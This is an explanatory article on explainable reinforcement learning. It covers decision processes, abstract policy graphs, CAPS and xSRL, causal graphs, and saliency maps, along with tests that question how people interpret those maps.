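# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: state-transition models, feature-based explanations, policy extraction and contrastive abstraction

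## What there is to explain in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. These agents have beaten human professionals at Go and poker, and researchers have also applied them to robots, traffic lights and heating systems.

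What the agent learns is usually stored in a neural network, as numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such agents understandable to people. The opaque network is only part of the difficulty. A program that labels photographs makes one decision at a time, so each label can be explained from the photograph alone, but an agent's move may make sense only because of what it leads to fifty steps later. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, Bekkemoen (2023) therefore says that an explanation of an agent should also cover short-term and long-term consequences, how the reward shapes the agent's goals, and how a change in the environment affects the agent.

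### The decision process

The standard mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, usually as a list of features such as position, speed or the angle of a joint. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

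An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. In general, a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability for each action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

Two further functions measure how good a policy is. The state-value function $V$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action-value function $Q$ is the total it can expect if it first takes some particular action and follows its policy from then on. The definitions that Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give can be rearranged so that each function appears in the other:

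$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s, a)$$

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

For example, a delivery robot at a junction can take a ramp or a corridor to the depot. It loses 1 point for battery use on the ramp and 4 points in the corridor. The corridor always leads to the depot, while the ramp leads there with probability 0.9 and otherwise the robot slides into a ditch. Reaching the depot earns 10 points, sliding into the ditch loses 50, and either one ends the trip. Then $Q$ for the ramp is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 3$, and $Q$ for the corridor is $-4 + 10 = 6$. A robot that takes the ramp 80% of the time has a value $V$ of 3.6 at the junction, less than the 6 it would have if it always took the corridor.

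Most training algorithms produce an estimate of $V$ or $Q$ along with the policy. An explanation method can therefore use this estimate instead of learning its own, as Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*.

### From a decision process to a chain

Suppose that training is over and the policy is fixed. The probability that the agent follows a given path of states and actions $\tau$, as Bekkemoen writes it, is a product with two factors for every step, one from the environment and one from the policy:

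$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Someone who only wants to know where the agent goes can drop the actions by summing over them, one step at a time:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and no choices left to make. For the robot that prefers the ramp, the probability of going from the junction to the ditch is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.08$, and the probability of going to the depot is 0.92. A robot that always takes the corridor has the same decision process but a different chain, in which the probability of going to the ditch is zero.

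The 8% combines how often the robot chooses the ramp with how slippery the ramp is, and nobody can separate the two from the chain alone. An explanation based on where an agent goes therefore also needs some record of its actions to show whether a bad outcome comes from a bad choice or a hard environment.

### Abstract states, and two graphs that look alike

The robot has three states, but a walking robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many, so a drawing of its full chain would not help a reader. The usual remedy is state abstraction, in which a function assigns every state to a group, called an abstract state, and the explanation treats each group as a single state.

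Grouping states into abstract states loses information. In Topin and Veloso's construction, the probability of moving from one abstract state to another is an average over the states in the starting group, so it holds for a randomly drawn member but may not hold for a particular one. They also assume that the next abstract state depends only on the present one. This assumption can fail even when the original process is Markov, because the agent's earlier path may carry information about which member of the group it is now in.

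Older work on abstraction aimed to make agents learn faster. It compressed the whole decision process, including its actions, usually before or during training. Topin and Veloso compress only the moves that occur under one finished policy. The result is a policy graph, a state-transition model of where a particular agent goes. They start from a log of past moves and discard every move whose action differs from the one the finished policy would take in that state.

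In *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, Davoodi and Komeili (2021) also start from a log, but they keep every move in it. They draw an edge between two groups of states if the log contains a move from one to the other, whichever agent made it, and they put no actions on the edges. The result is an environment graph, which they call "environment specific and agent agnostic".

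Policy graphs and environment graphs are easy to confuse because both are drawn as circles joined by arrows. If a robot always uses the corridor, its policy graph has no arrow to the ditch. The environment graph has one if an earlier robot, or an earlier version of this one, slid off the ramp. A person needs the policy graph to find out whether this robot will end up in the ditch, and the environment graph to find out whether there is a ditch within reach. The environment graph still depends partly on agents, since it holds only the moves that some agent tried, and it will not show the ditch if no robot took the ramp during logging.

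### Local, global, readable, copied

A local explanation covers one decision, or the decisions in a small neighbourhood of states, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. One representation can support both kinds of explanation. For example, Topin and Veloso build a graph of the entire policy and then use it to put single actions in context.

Agents can also be made understandable either before or after training. Some policies are readable by design because the agent's designers chose a simple form for them, such as a short list of rules, before training. Post-hoc explanations are produced after training and leave the original agent unchanged. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) reserve "interpretability" for the passive quality of a model that a person can read, and "explainability" for actively producing an account of a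 model that a person cannot read. Usage is not settled, and Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no single definition of either term. They proposed a demanding one, under which a non-expert should be able to predict what the model will do.

A model's readability depends on its size as well as its form. Glanois and colleagues note that a person can work through a small decision tree by hand but not a very deep one, and that a neural network with only a few hidden units might be simple enough to follow.

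The most common way to explain an agent after training is with a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the original policy. Researchers usually run the original agent, record which action it takes in which state, and train the surrogate to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The surrogate learns only from the recorded states, so it may go wrong in new ones. Also, a person who reads the surrogate learns how it works, which may differ from how the original policy works.

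How much that matters depends on fidelity, which is how closely an explanation agrees with the agent it explains. For surrogates, Bekkemoen describes the natural measure, the share of cases in which the copy gives the same output as the original. For explanations that pick out important features or moments, Cheng and colleagues describe a different test, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marked as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A score of 95% on one measure is no evidence of a high score on the other. A copy that scores high on the first measure can also be wrong in important cases. For example, a copy of the corridor robot could match it in 99 states out of 100 and take the ramp in the hundredth.

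### Four questions about one agent

Bekkemoen lists six questions that people ask an agent: how it works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how to get it to act differently. No single kind of explanation answers them all. Researchers have developed four kinds at length, which start from different questions.

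- Where does the agent go? A state-transition model, such as an abstract policy graph, maps the moves between groups of states.
- Which features matter? A feature-based explanation scores the inputs behind an action, or gives a direction of risk, the change in the state that most increases the chance of reaching a dangerous state nearby.
- What rule does the agent follow? Policy extraction produces a readable copy of the policy, as the algorithm VIPER does with decision trees, and a small enough copy is open to mathematical proof.
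- What changed? Contrastive abstraction groups states so that the differences between two agents, or two versions of one agent, show as clearly as possible.

Psychological research on how people explain things to one another supports asking the last question. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws on the finding that people rarely ask "why P?" on its own. People usually mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid, and the choice of Q determines which causes are worth mentioning.

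Rachum and colleagues also identify a gap that affects all four questions. Papers in the field constantly use the word "behaviour" without formally defining it, sometimes as a synonym for the policy. They propose to define a behaviour by a function that takes a policy and returns a number, which is larger when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Their example is a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of all requests. The problem is how often it plays the song. Each individual choice may be unobjectionable, so explaining one action doesn't reveal the problem, while explaining the whole policy covers far too much.

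### No agreed way to sort the methods

The field has no standard classification, so the four questions are one of several possible. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and reports "no consensus" on how to arrange them. Saulières sorts them first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Milani and colleagues sort 49 papers into three different classes: the features behind single actions, the influence of training and of the decision process, and long-term behaviour. Bekkemoen separates agents that are simple from the start (18 studies), agents modified before training to explain themselves (61), and explanations added afterwards (112), with a few studies in more than one class. Cheng and colleagues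 divide the field by features, states, training data and models.

The same work can fall into very different categories. The table shows this for three examples: abstract policy graphs, VIPER, and a 2016 study by Zahavy and colleagues, who clustered the internal representations of an Atari-playing network and examined the transitions between clusters.

| Work | Milani and colleagues | Saulières | Another placement |
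|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract policy graphs | Long-term behaviour | Surrogate policy, in the form of a graph | Policy readable by design (Davoodi and Komeili) |
| VIPER | Features behind single actions | Surrogate policy, in the form of a decision tree | Explanation of the policy (Rachum and colleagues) |
| Zahavy and colleagues' clusters | Long-term behaviour | Visual analysis | Explanation by features (Cheng and colleagues) |

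Some of these differences are matters of emphasis, since a decision tree both shows which features led to an action and copies a whole policy. The disagreement over abstract policy graphs is more substantive, and Saulières has the stronger case. Topin and Veloso build the graph from an already trained policy, so the agent itself is no more readable than before. Yet "surrogate" does not fully describe the graph, because the graph also predicts which group of states comes next, which a decision tree that copies the policy does not do.

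The surveys' counts are only a rough guide to how much work has been done on each kind of explanation, because they depend on how methods are classified. Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on surrogates. The 54 include at least a dozen that were not intended as explanation methods. The surrogates include 17 decision trees and 9 graphs, and the rest are programs, rules and equations. The sub-totals for all these types add up to 35, so one of the figures is off by one. The 9 graphs leave out ASAP, a 2023 method by Bekkemoen and Langseth that also draws a Markov chain over abstract states, because Saulières files it under ways of making the decision process readable. Davoodi and Komeili's method is in a class called "Others" with only one other method.

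Still, some of the imbalances are too large to be a result of how the papers were classified. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining policies and 105 on explaining actions, but only 17 on learning, 11 on sequences of moves and 3 on the agent's objectives. Saulières found only two works that aimed to compare policies. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

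## Explaining an agent by a graph of where it goes

A supervisor who has an agent's policy and value function still cannot see what will happen between the next action and the end of the task. Topin and Veloso argue that the supervisor then has to trust the agent's evaluation blindly. Marking the pixels or features behind one action helps only a little, because a supervisor can know why a robot turned left without knowing where it is heading. The supervisor also cannot judge from single decisions whether the agent is competent overall. On this view, an explanation should show the course of the agent's behaviour and explain single actions by their place in it.

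### Clusters inside an Atari player

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked for this course of behaviour inside deep Q-networks (DQNs). These are neural networks that learn to play Atari games from the screen by estimating $Q$. For each game, they recorded 120,000 game states and the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. They arranged the states on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts points with similar activity close together. Two screens can therefore be close on the map if the network represents them similarly, even if they look different.

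Next they turned the map into a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), a state-transition model in which clusters replace single states and skills replace single actions. A skill is whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and entering the next. Ordinary clustering ignores the order of events, so they modified k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, so that it also used the states just before and after each one. They used the recorded games to estimate how long each skill lasts, how much reward it yields and how often the agent chooses it. They built models with 15 to 25 clusters and selected one by four criteria: agreement with the network's value estimates, compact clusters, few moves out of each cluster, and few alternative destinations. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better, although beating random clusters is a weak test.

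In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the clusters showed that the agent follows a two-phase plan. It first digs a tunnel up the left side, then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as it can. Once the agent enters the digging clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is complete.

In Seaquest, the map helped to explain why the DQN scored only about 5,000 points, against roughly 100,000 for human experts. The player steers a submarine and earns a large bonus for bringing six divers to the surface. But the network's value estimates did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never collected more than two divers, and it sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies.

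Zahavy and colleagues programmed features for each game, such as the oxygen level, then coloured the map by these features and inspected it by eye. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automated the clustering, drew the graph on top of the map and labelled each cluster with its average image. These labels work best where the agent does one thing. In Breakout, one node clearly shows tunnel digging, but two nodes with more exits have confusing average images and no well-defined skill.

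Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the graph can help detect games that are going badly. They estimated one set of transition probabilities from the agent's best games and another from its worst. Then they followed 60 new games and flagged a game once its transitions matched the worst set more closely. The unflagged games scored 36% above the average of all games in Breakout, 20% above it in Seaquest and 4.7% above it in Pacman. They call these performance gains, but nobody took over the flagged games. The graph is therefore useful for identifying games that go badly, but the test didn't show that it can improve them.

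### Putting a group of states into words

An average image can't usefully label a group of joint angles or speeds. In a 2017 study of robots that explain their own controllers, Hayes and Shah instead used predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the cart is moving left". A person supplies the predicates, and the program uses them to describe the group of states a question is about.

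The difficulty with Hayes and Shah's method is its rule for choosing predicates. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method uses a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group, so a single exception removes it, and more data bring more exceptions. In the paper's three examples from Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the method produced a full sentence for one group of states, only "Cart is moving left" for another, and nothing for the third.

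Another option is to group states by predicates from the start. Saulières describes two later methods that do this. In a 2024 method by Domenech i Vila and colleagues, each node is a logical formula. A 2022 method puts states that satisfy the same predicates into one node and finds the arrows with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The labels are then exact, but whoever writes the predicates also decides which differences between states the graph can show.

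### How to build an abstract policy graph

Topin and Veloso wanted groups that depend on how the agent treats its states, without a person to form them. Their algorithm needs a deterministic policy, its value function, a log of moves, and a description of each state by features that are either 0 or 1. It has five steps:

1. Keep the logged moves that the finished policy would also make, and sort them into groups by action.
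2. Within each group, score every feature by its effect on the value of the states.
3. Find the highest score in any group and split that group in two, with the feature at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other.
4. Score the new groups and repeat until no score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.
5. Draw an arrow from each group to every group that its moves lead to, with the share of moves as the probability.

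The score comes from an existing technique, the Feature Importance Ranking Measure. For a group of states $c$ and a feature $f$ it is

$$I_f(c) = \big(q_{f0}(c) - q_{f1}(c)\big)\sqrt{p_{f0}(c)\,p_{f1}(c)}$$

Here $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values $V$ of those states. Suppose a delivery robot has a full battery in half of a group's states. If the average value is 8 with a full battery and 2 without one, the score is $(2 - 8) \times 0.5 = -3$. The algorithm ignores the sign, so it would split this group if 3 were the highest score and above the threshold. After the split, the battery feature is constant within each part and scores zero, so the algorithm never splits those states on it again.

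The splits describe every node exactly, and they also explain individual actions. The features used to form a node are the relevant ones for any state in it, because changing one of them would move the state to a different node.

Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions. They reason that if a feature scores below the threshold, flipping it isn't expected to change the value by more than that gap. The formula doesn't quite support this, because the square root is at most 0.5. A feature with a score of 1 therefore changes the average value by at least 2, and by about 10 if it is present in only 1% of the group's states. As a result, the algorithm can fail to split on a rare but important feature. It can also miss features that matter only in combination. If a door opens only when two switches are in the same position, the switches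 may each have no effect on the average value, and the algorithm would then split on neither.

### The PrereqWorld tests

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, an artificial production task. The agent has to make a target item out of other items, which may need components of their own. Making an item usually uses up its components, and the agent loses one point for each step that doesn't complete the target item. A state is the set of items the agent holds, so a task with $m$ items has $2^m$ states.

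A person can check the resulting graph against the rules of the task. In one example with eight items, a node covers all the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3. The agent always makes item 1 in these states, which matches the rules, since items 2 and 3 are the components of item 1.

A larger test used graphs built from only some of the states to classify the features of individual states as important or unimportant. The tasks had 15 items, or 32,768 states. The classifications were correct over 93% of the time with graphs built from 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time with 80%. Each result covers 1,000 states in each of 100 random tasks. The percentages include features correctly classified as unimportant, so they don't measure the share of important features that the graphs identified.

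In another test, the number of states ranged from 32 to 1,073,741,824. Each extra item doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso conclude that the size of a graph depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. That is plausible, but they generated the tasks so that the expected number of actions was about twice the number of items, or roughly 60 for the largest task. They also gave the algorithm half as many sampled moves as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million for the largest task. The test shows that a small graph can summarise a huge state space, but not whether such a graph can be found from a small sample of moves.

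Topin and Veloso computed all the policies by value iteration rather than with a neural network. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state, using a known transition function, until the values stop changing. A network's value estimates contain errors, and because the graph-building algorithm splits on differences in value, an error can create a meaningless split or hide an important one. The algorithm accepts any value function, but the PrereqWorld results cannot show how well it works with an inaccurate one.

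### CAPS: smaller graphs with sentences on them

McCalmon and colleagues worked with neural networks. Their method, CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), also handles continuous states and policies that choose actions at random. It starts from fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. The clustering algorithm CLTree adds evenly spread artificial points to the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The branches that isolate real points become the clusters, and cutting the tree at a different height gives a coarser or finer graph.

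CAPS selects the height $l$ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|$$

$C_l$ is the set of clusters at that height. The first term, $\zeta$, is a value error, the mean squared difference between the average value of the states in a cluster and the value that the graph's transition probabilities imply. The second term is the average entropy of the actions in a cluster, which is zero if the agent takes the same action in every state of the cluster. The third adds $\alpha$ for every node, because finer graphs tend to be more accurate but harder to read. The formula for the implied value leaves out the reward for the step itself, so in a task with a reward at every step even a perfect graph would have some value error.

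CAPS labels the clusters after forming them, so a poor choice of predicates spoils the labels without affecting the graph's accuracy. It relaxes Hayes and Shah's rule by keeping any predicate that holds in more than a set share of the cluster's states. The user marks predicates that exclude each other, such as "moving fast" and "moving slow", and CAPS joins those with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated and "or" otherwise. Every cluster gets a description, but some descriptions are uninformative. For the Cartpole cluster that Hayes and Shah's method could not describe, the CAPS label includes "cart is either moving left or right", which rules out only a cart at rest.

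CAPS also highlights critical states, where the agent's choice of action supposedly matters most. These are the 10% of nodes with the lowest average entropy in the agent's choices, meaning that the agent is most certain what to do. For deterministic policies, CAPS uses the largest difference in $Q$ between two actions instead of entropy. Certainty is an imperfect sign of importance, since an agent can be certain of one action when another would work just as well. Because the percentage is fixed, CAPS also highlights nodes in tasks that have no critical states.

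The method is at its best in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up. In the CAPS graph, the car first alternates between actions at the bottom to build up speed. High on the left slope it reaches a critical node, where it usually stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it down and up the other side. Someone who saw only the action "do not accelerate" might well think it was a mistake.

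McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of steps on which the agent took the action that the graph predicted. They ran about 2,000 steps in each of five environments (Blackjack, Cliffworld, Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car) and averaged over ten graphs per method. CAPS did as well as or better than Topin and Veloso's method and Zahavy and colleagues' method in every environment except the grid-based Cliffworld. Topin and Veloso's method did better there because the policy was regular enough for the method to memorise which action goes with which state. Fidelity was similar for agents trained with DQN and with PPO, a standard algorithm for stochastic policies. The test checks only the predicted actions, not the graph's predictions of where the agent goes next.

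CAPS graphs can also become large. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adapted CAPS to teams of agents, with one graph per agent, and counted 265 to 1,274 nodes across four tasks. The paper's proposed diagrams have 7 to 20 nodes, but each covers a single episode, while the adapted graphs cover 100.

### Adding risk to the graph

A CAPS graph shows what an agent does but not how dangerous its actions are. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) labels the actions at each node with their expected future reward and their expected future penalty for breaking safety rules. It trains a separate estimator for the risk, so it works on any finished policy without access to the policy's internals. If an agent has a second policy that takes over in dangerous situations, xSRL also labels each arrow as a task decision or a safety decision, depending on which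 policy made most of the choices at that node.

Developers can use the graph to look for weaknesses. They find the nodes with the highest risk, force the agent to take harmful actions there, and draw a second graph of what happens. To repair the agent without retraining it, they add a shield that replaces any action whose estimated risk is above a limit.

Shefin and colleagues report exact fidelity figures for a task in which an agent steers around obstacles to a goal. The graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions when it was undisturbed and 42.8% when it was under attack. For three agents with safety measures, whose safety the graph should help to demonstrate, it predicted only 31.7% to 34.3%. In their introduction, they put the error in estimated risk below 33.5%, but in their results only one of five agents meets that figure, and the worst error is 62.8%. Averaging risk over the states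 in a node is also a problem for a safety tool, because one very dangerous state among nine harmless ones raises the average only slightly.

### The cost of merging states

The main objection to all of these graphs is that merging states can break the Markov property, which any multi-step prediction relies on.

Zahavy and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent walks to a ball and returns by the same route. A graph that groups states by position puts the outward and return journeys into the same nodes. From a node halfway along, half of the recorded moves lead towards the ball and half lead back. Each probability is correct as an average, but chaining two of them implies that an agent on its way out has a 50% chance of turning round halfway, which it never does.

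Merging states can also make a predictable agent look random. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "still not necessarily Markovian", and that a cluster combining several situations will look like a random choice between skills, even if the agent and the game are both predictable. In Mountain Car, the mixture of actions at the node for the bottom of the valley could come from a policy that chooses at random, or from merging states in which the car has different speeds.

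Researchers in this literature defend the merged chain only as an approximation, one that is close enough and gets closer with better features. In the maze, Zahavy and colleagues mirrored the coordinates of the return journey so that the two routes no longer overlapped, and the clusters then matched the agent's skills. They argue that DQNs learn this kind of representation on their own. As evidence, they show that the values computed from the graph are very similar to the network's own estimates. In most clusters, the agent also earned more reward in games where it more often took the option rated highest in the graph.

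Topin and Veloso tested the assumption more directly by using their graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead and comparing the predictions with the true probabilities. The predictions were consistently correct in deterministic versions of PrereqWorld. In two versions with randomness, accuracy declined steadily as the number of steps increased, but with no sudden drop. They concluded that the assumption is reasonable.

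This is better evidence than matching values, since two different routes can earn the same total reward. But PrereqWorld is a favourable case because every step carries the same penalty. The value of a state is in effect a count of the steps left, so grouping by value separates early stages of the task from late ones. In a task with several kinds of reward, states with equal values may have little else in common. A single arrow is therefore more trustworthy than a long path, and it makes sense to compare a long path with recordings of the agent before relying on it.

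### Grouping states by the policy's own routes

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by the likely paths between them rather than by value. The method first computes the most probable path between every pair of states under the policy. It then groups states with likely paths between them into meta-states. A state also tends to join a meta-state if many of the paths out of that meta-state pass through it. Finally, the method selects a few strategic states in each meta-state that lie on many of the paths out and are far from one another.

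In a maze of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. Where a room had two doors, the method gave priority to the one that led straight to the room with the goal. Grouping the same maze by action, as a decision tree does, scattered each group across several rooms. People can follow a description like "head for that door", but an accurate list of all the squares where the agent moves up is hard to picture.

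The calculation requires every pair of states, which is impossible in a large game. Luss and colleagues include only the states within a few moves of a starting point: six moves in a game with a key and a door, and eight in a small version of Pacman. The result explains where the agent is heading from that point, but it doesn't cover the whole policy, as Topin and Veloso wanted their explanations to do.

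### Graphs of causes

A policy graph shows which situations follow one another but not what causes them. In a causal graph, each node is a variable, such as the number of soldiers in a strategy game, and an arrow means that one variable influences another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the action influence model, a causal graph in which each arrow is also tied to an action. A person draws the arrows in advance, and regression models estimate the strength of each influence while the agent trains.

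Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward, and reports the first and last links. To explain why the agent did not build barracks, the program simulates the conditions under which barracks would have been the right choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. The agent has one supply depot, while the simulation has three, so the agent builds a depot to eventually destroy more enemy units and buildings.

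Sources disagree about how accurate these models are. Madumal and colleagues tested them in six environments and judged them accurate enough to predict the agent's next action. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, reports that the equations predicted actions poorly and that a later "distal" model replaced them with a decision tree. The models also grow quickly, because a full model needs a separate equation for every combination of action and variable, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) explains.

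Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, argue against tying arrows to actions. In a strategy game with many units, an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" is always present when those units attack, so it shows only what someone watching the game can already see. They removed the actions and used an algorithm to find the arrows. For each pair of variables, the algorithm estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other, with all other variables held fixed. It keeps the arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. In one situation from the game MicroRTS, the resulting graph linked more barracks to more archers, and more archers to fewer heavy enemy units. A few moves later, an archer from the new barracks destroyed a heavy enemy unit.

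Zhang and colleagues used their graphs to predict the actions of agents in four environments. The predictions were more accurate than a decision tree's in Lunar Lander (88.7% against 85.1%), a two-player version of Pong (90.2% against 88.3%) and a small version of MicroRTS (86.0% against 80.3%), but less accurate in Cartpole (91.4% against 94.1%). The test included only cases where the graph had an arrow pointing to the action, so it doesn't cover decisions for which the method found no cause.

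Calling the arrows causes also requires that no important variable is missing. Zhang and colleagues assume this, but their variables for MicroRTS are unit counts and elapsed time, and the units' positions surely matter too. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an ICLR paper, adds random changes to the agent's actions while the agent is running and measures the effect on total reward. This separates causes from coincidences more reliably than analysing a log of undisturbed behaviour.

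### Agents that are graphs

Explanations from all of these methods can differ from what the agent actually does. An agent that uses a transition graph to make its decisions avoids that problem. Kolonin (2026), in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, built such an agent for Breakout. Its graph records which state followed each short sequence of states, how often, and how useful the move was. When the agent destroys a brick or loses a life, it raises or lowers the usefulness of every move since the last such event by the same amount. To choose an action, it looks up the current sequence, or the most similar one recorded, and takes the action with the highest usefulness. Anyone can trace a decision back to the graph entries that produced it.

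In one run, the agent averaged 196 points after 41 million frames, compared with 168 for an early DQN after 50 million. But results depended heavily on chance. Across 30 random starting points, the average over the first 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30, below the human average of 31. Kolonin also used a program written for this game to reduce the screen to the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, and concedes that this may give the agent an unfair advantage over agents that learn from pixels.

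The Markov problem also affected the agent in the experiments. The agent could not reach high scores from scratch with a single state as its key, because one position of the ball doesn't show which way it is moving. With two successive states as the key, some runs averaged more than 400 points.

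## Explaining an agent by the features that matter

A policy graph can show that a walking robot is heading for a fall, but someone who wants to correct the robot also needs to know which features of its current state make a fall likely. In Bipedal Walker, a standard test task, the simulated robot's state has 24 features, including joint angles, speeds and distance readings. An intensive care patient's record may have 47, and a screen from an Atari game has thousands of pixels. Nobody can follow that many numbers at once, and in any one situation most of them make little difference. Feature-based explanations pick out the few that matter. Davoodi and Komeili add that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple around a single decision.

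### Saliency maps

Much of the early work concerned agents that play video games from the screen. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a network's output. Some maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly. Changing the pixels along the gradient tends to produce images that could never occur in the game, and the maps are often hard to read.

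Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time instead. If blurring the ball changes the network's output a lot, then the ball's position mattered. Their score for a patch centred on pixel $(i, j)$ at time $t$ is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around $(i, j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the network's raw action scores, before it turns them into probabilities. They made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of $V$.

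Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. They had assumed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the saliency map, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works only because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. In Breakout, the part of the wall where the agent digs its tunnel became salient quite suddenly and stayed so until the tunnel was finished.

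### Moving the tunnel

These conclusions are guesses about why certain pixels are salient, and researchers rarely tested such guesses. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

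Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses by changing the game, because blurring a patch produces a screen that the game would never show. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a researcher can move any object and still get a legitimate screen.

In Breakout, they tested the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If agents do, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. But the tunnel became more salient when they shifted the bricks to one side and less salient when they shifted them to the other. Reflecting the whole scene did not produce a reflected saliency map either.

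In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggests that the agent uses the score as a guide to where it is in the game. Atrey and colleagues tested this by freezing the score, resetting it, randomising it or making it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the tests, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

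Enemies in Amidar also seemed to be more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, the pattern was weak for one enemy and weakly reversed for another. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but not for explaining it. Their results cast more doubt on how people interpret the maps than on the maps themselves. A Breakout agent may have learned to dig a tunnel in only one place, and a map that doesn't follow the tunnel when it is moved would then be accurate. In Amidar, the score affected the agent, as the map indicated, but the map could not show how. Atrey and colleagues chose hypotheses that looked interesting and tested one type of agent on two games, so we can't infer from the study how many of the 46 claims are false.

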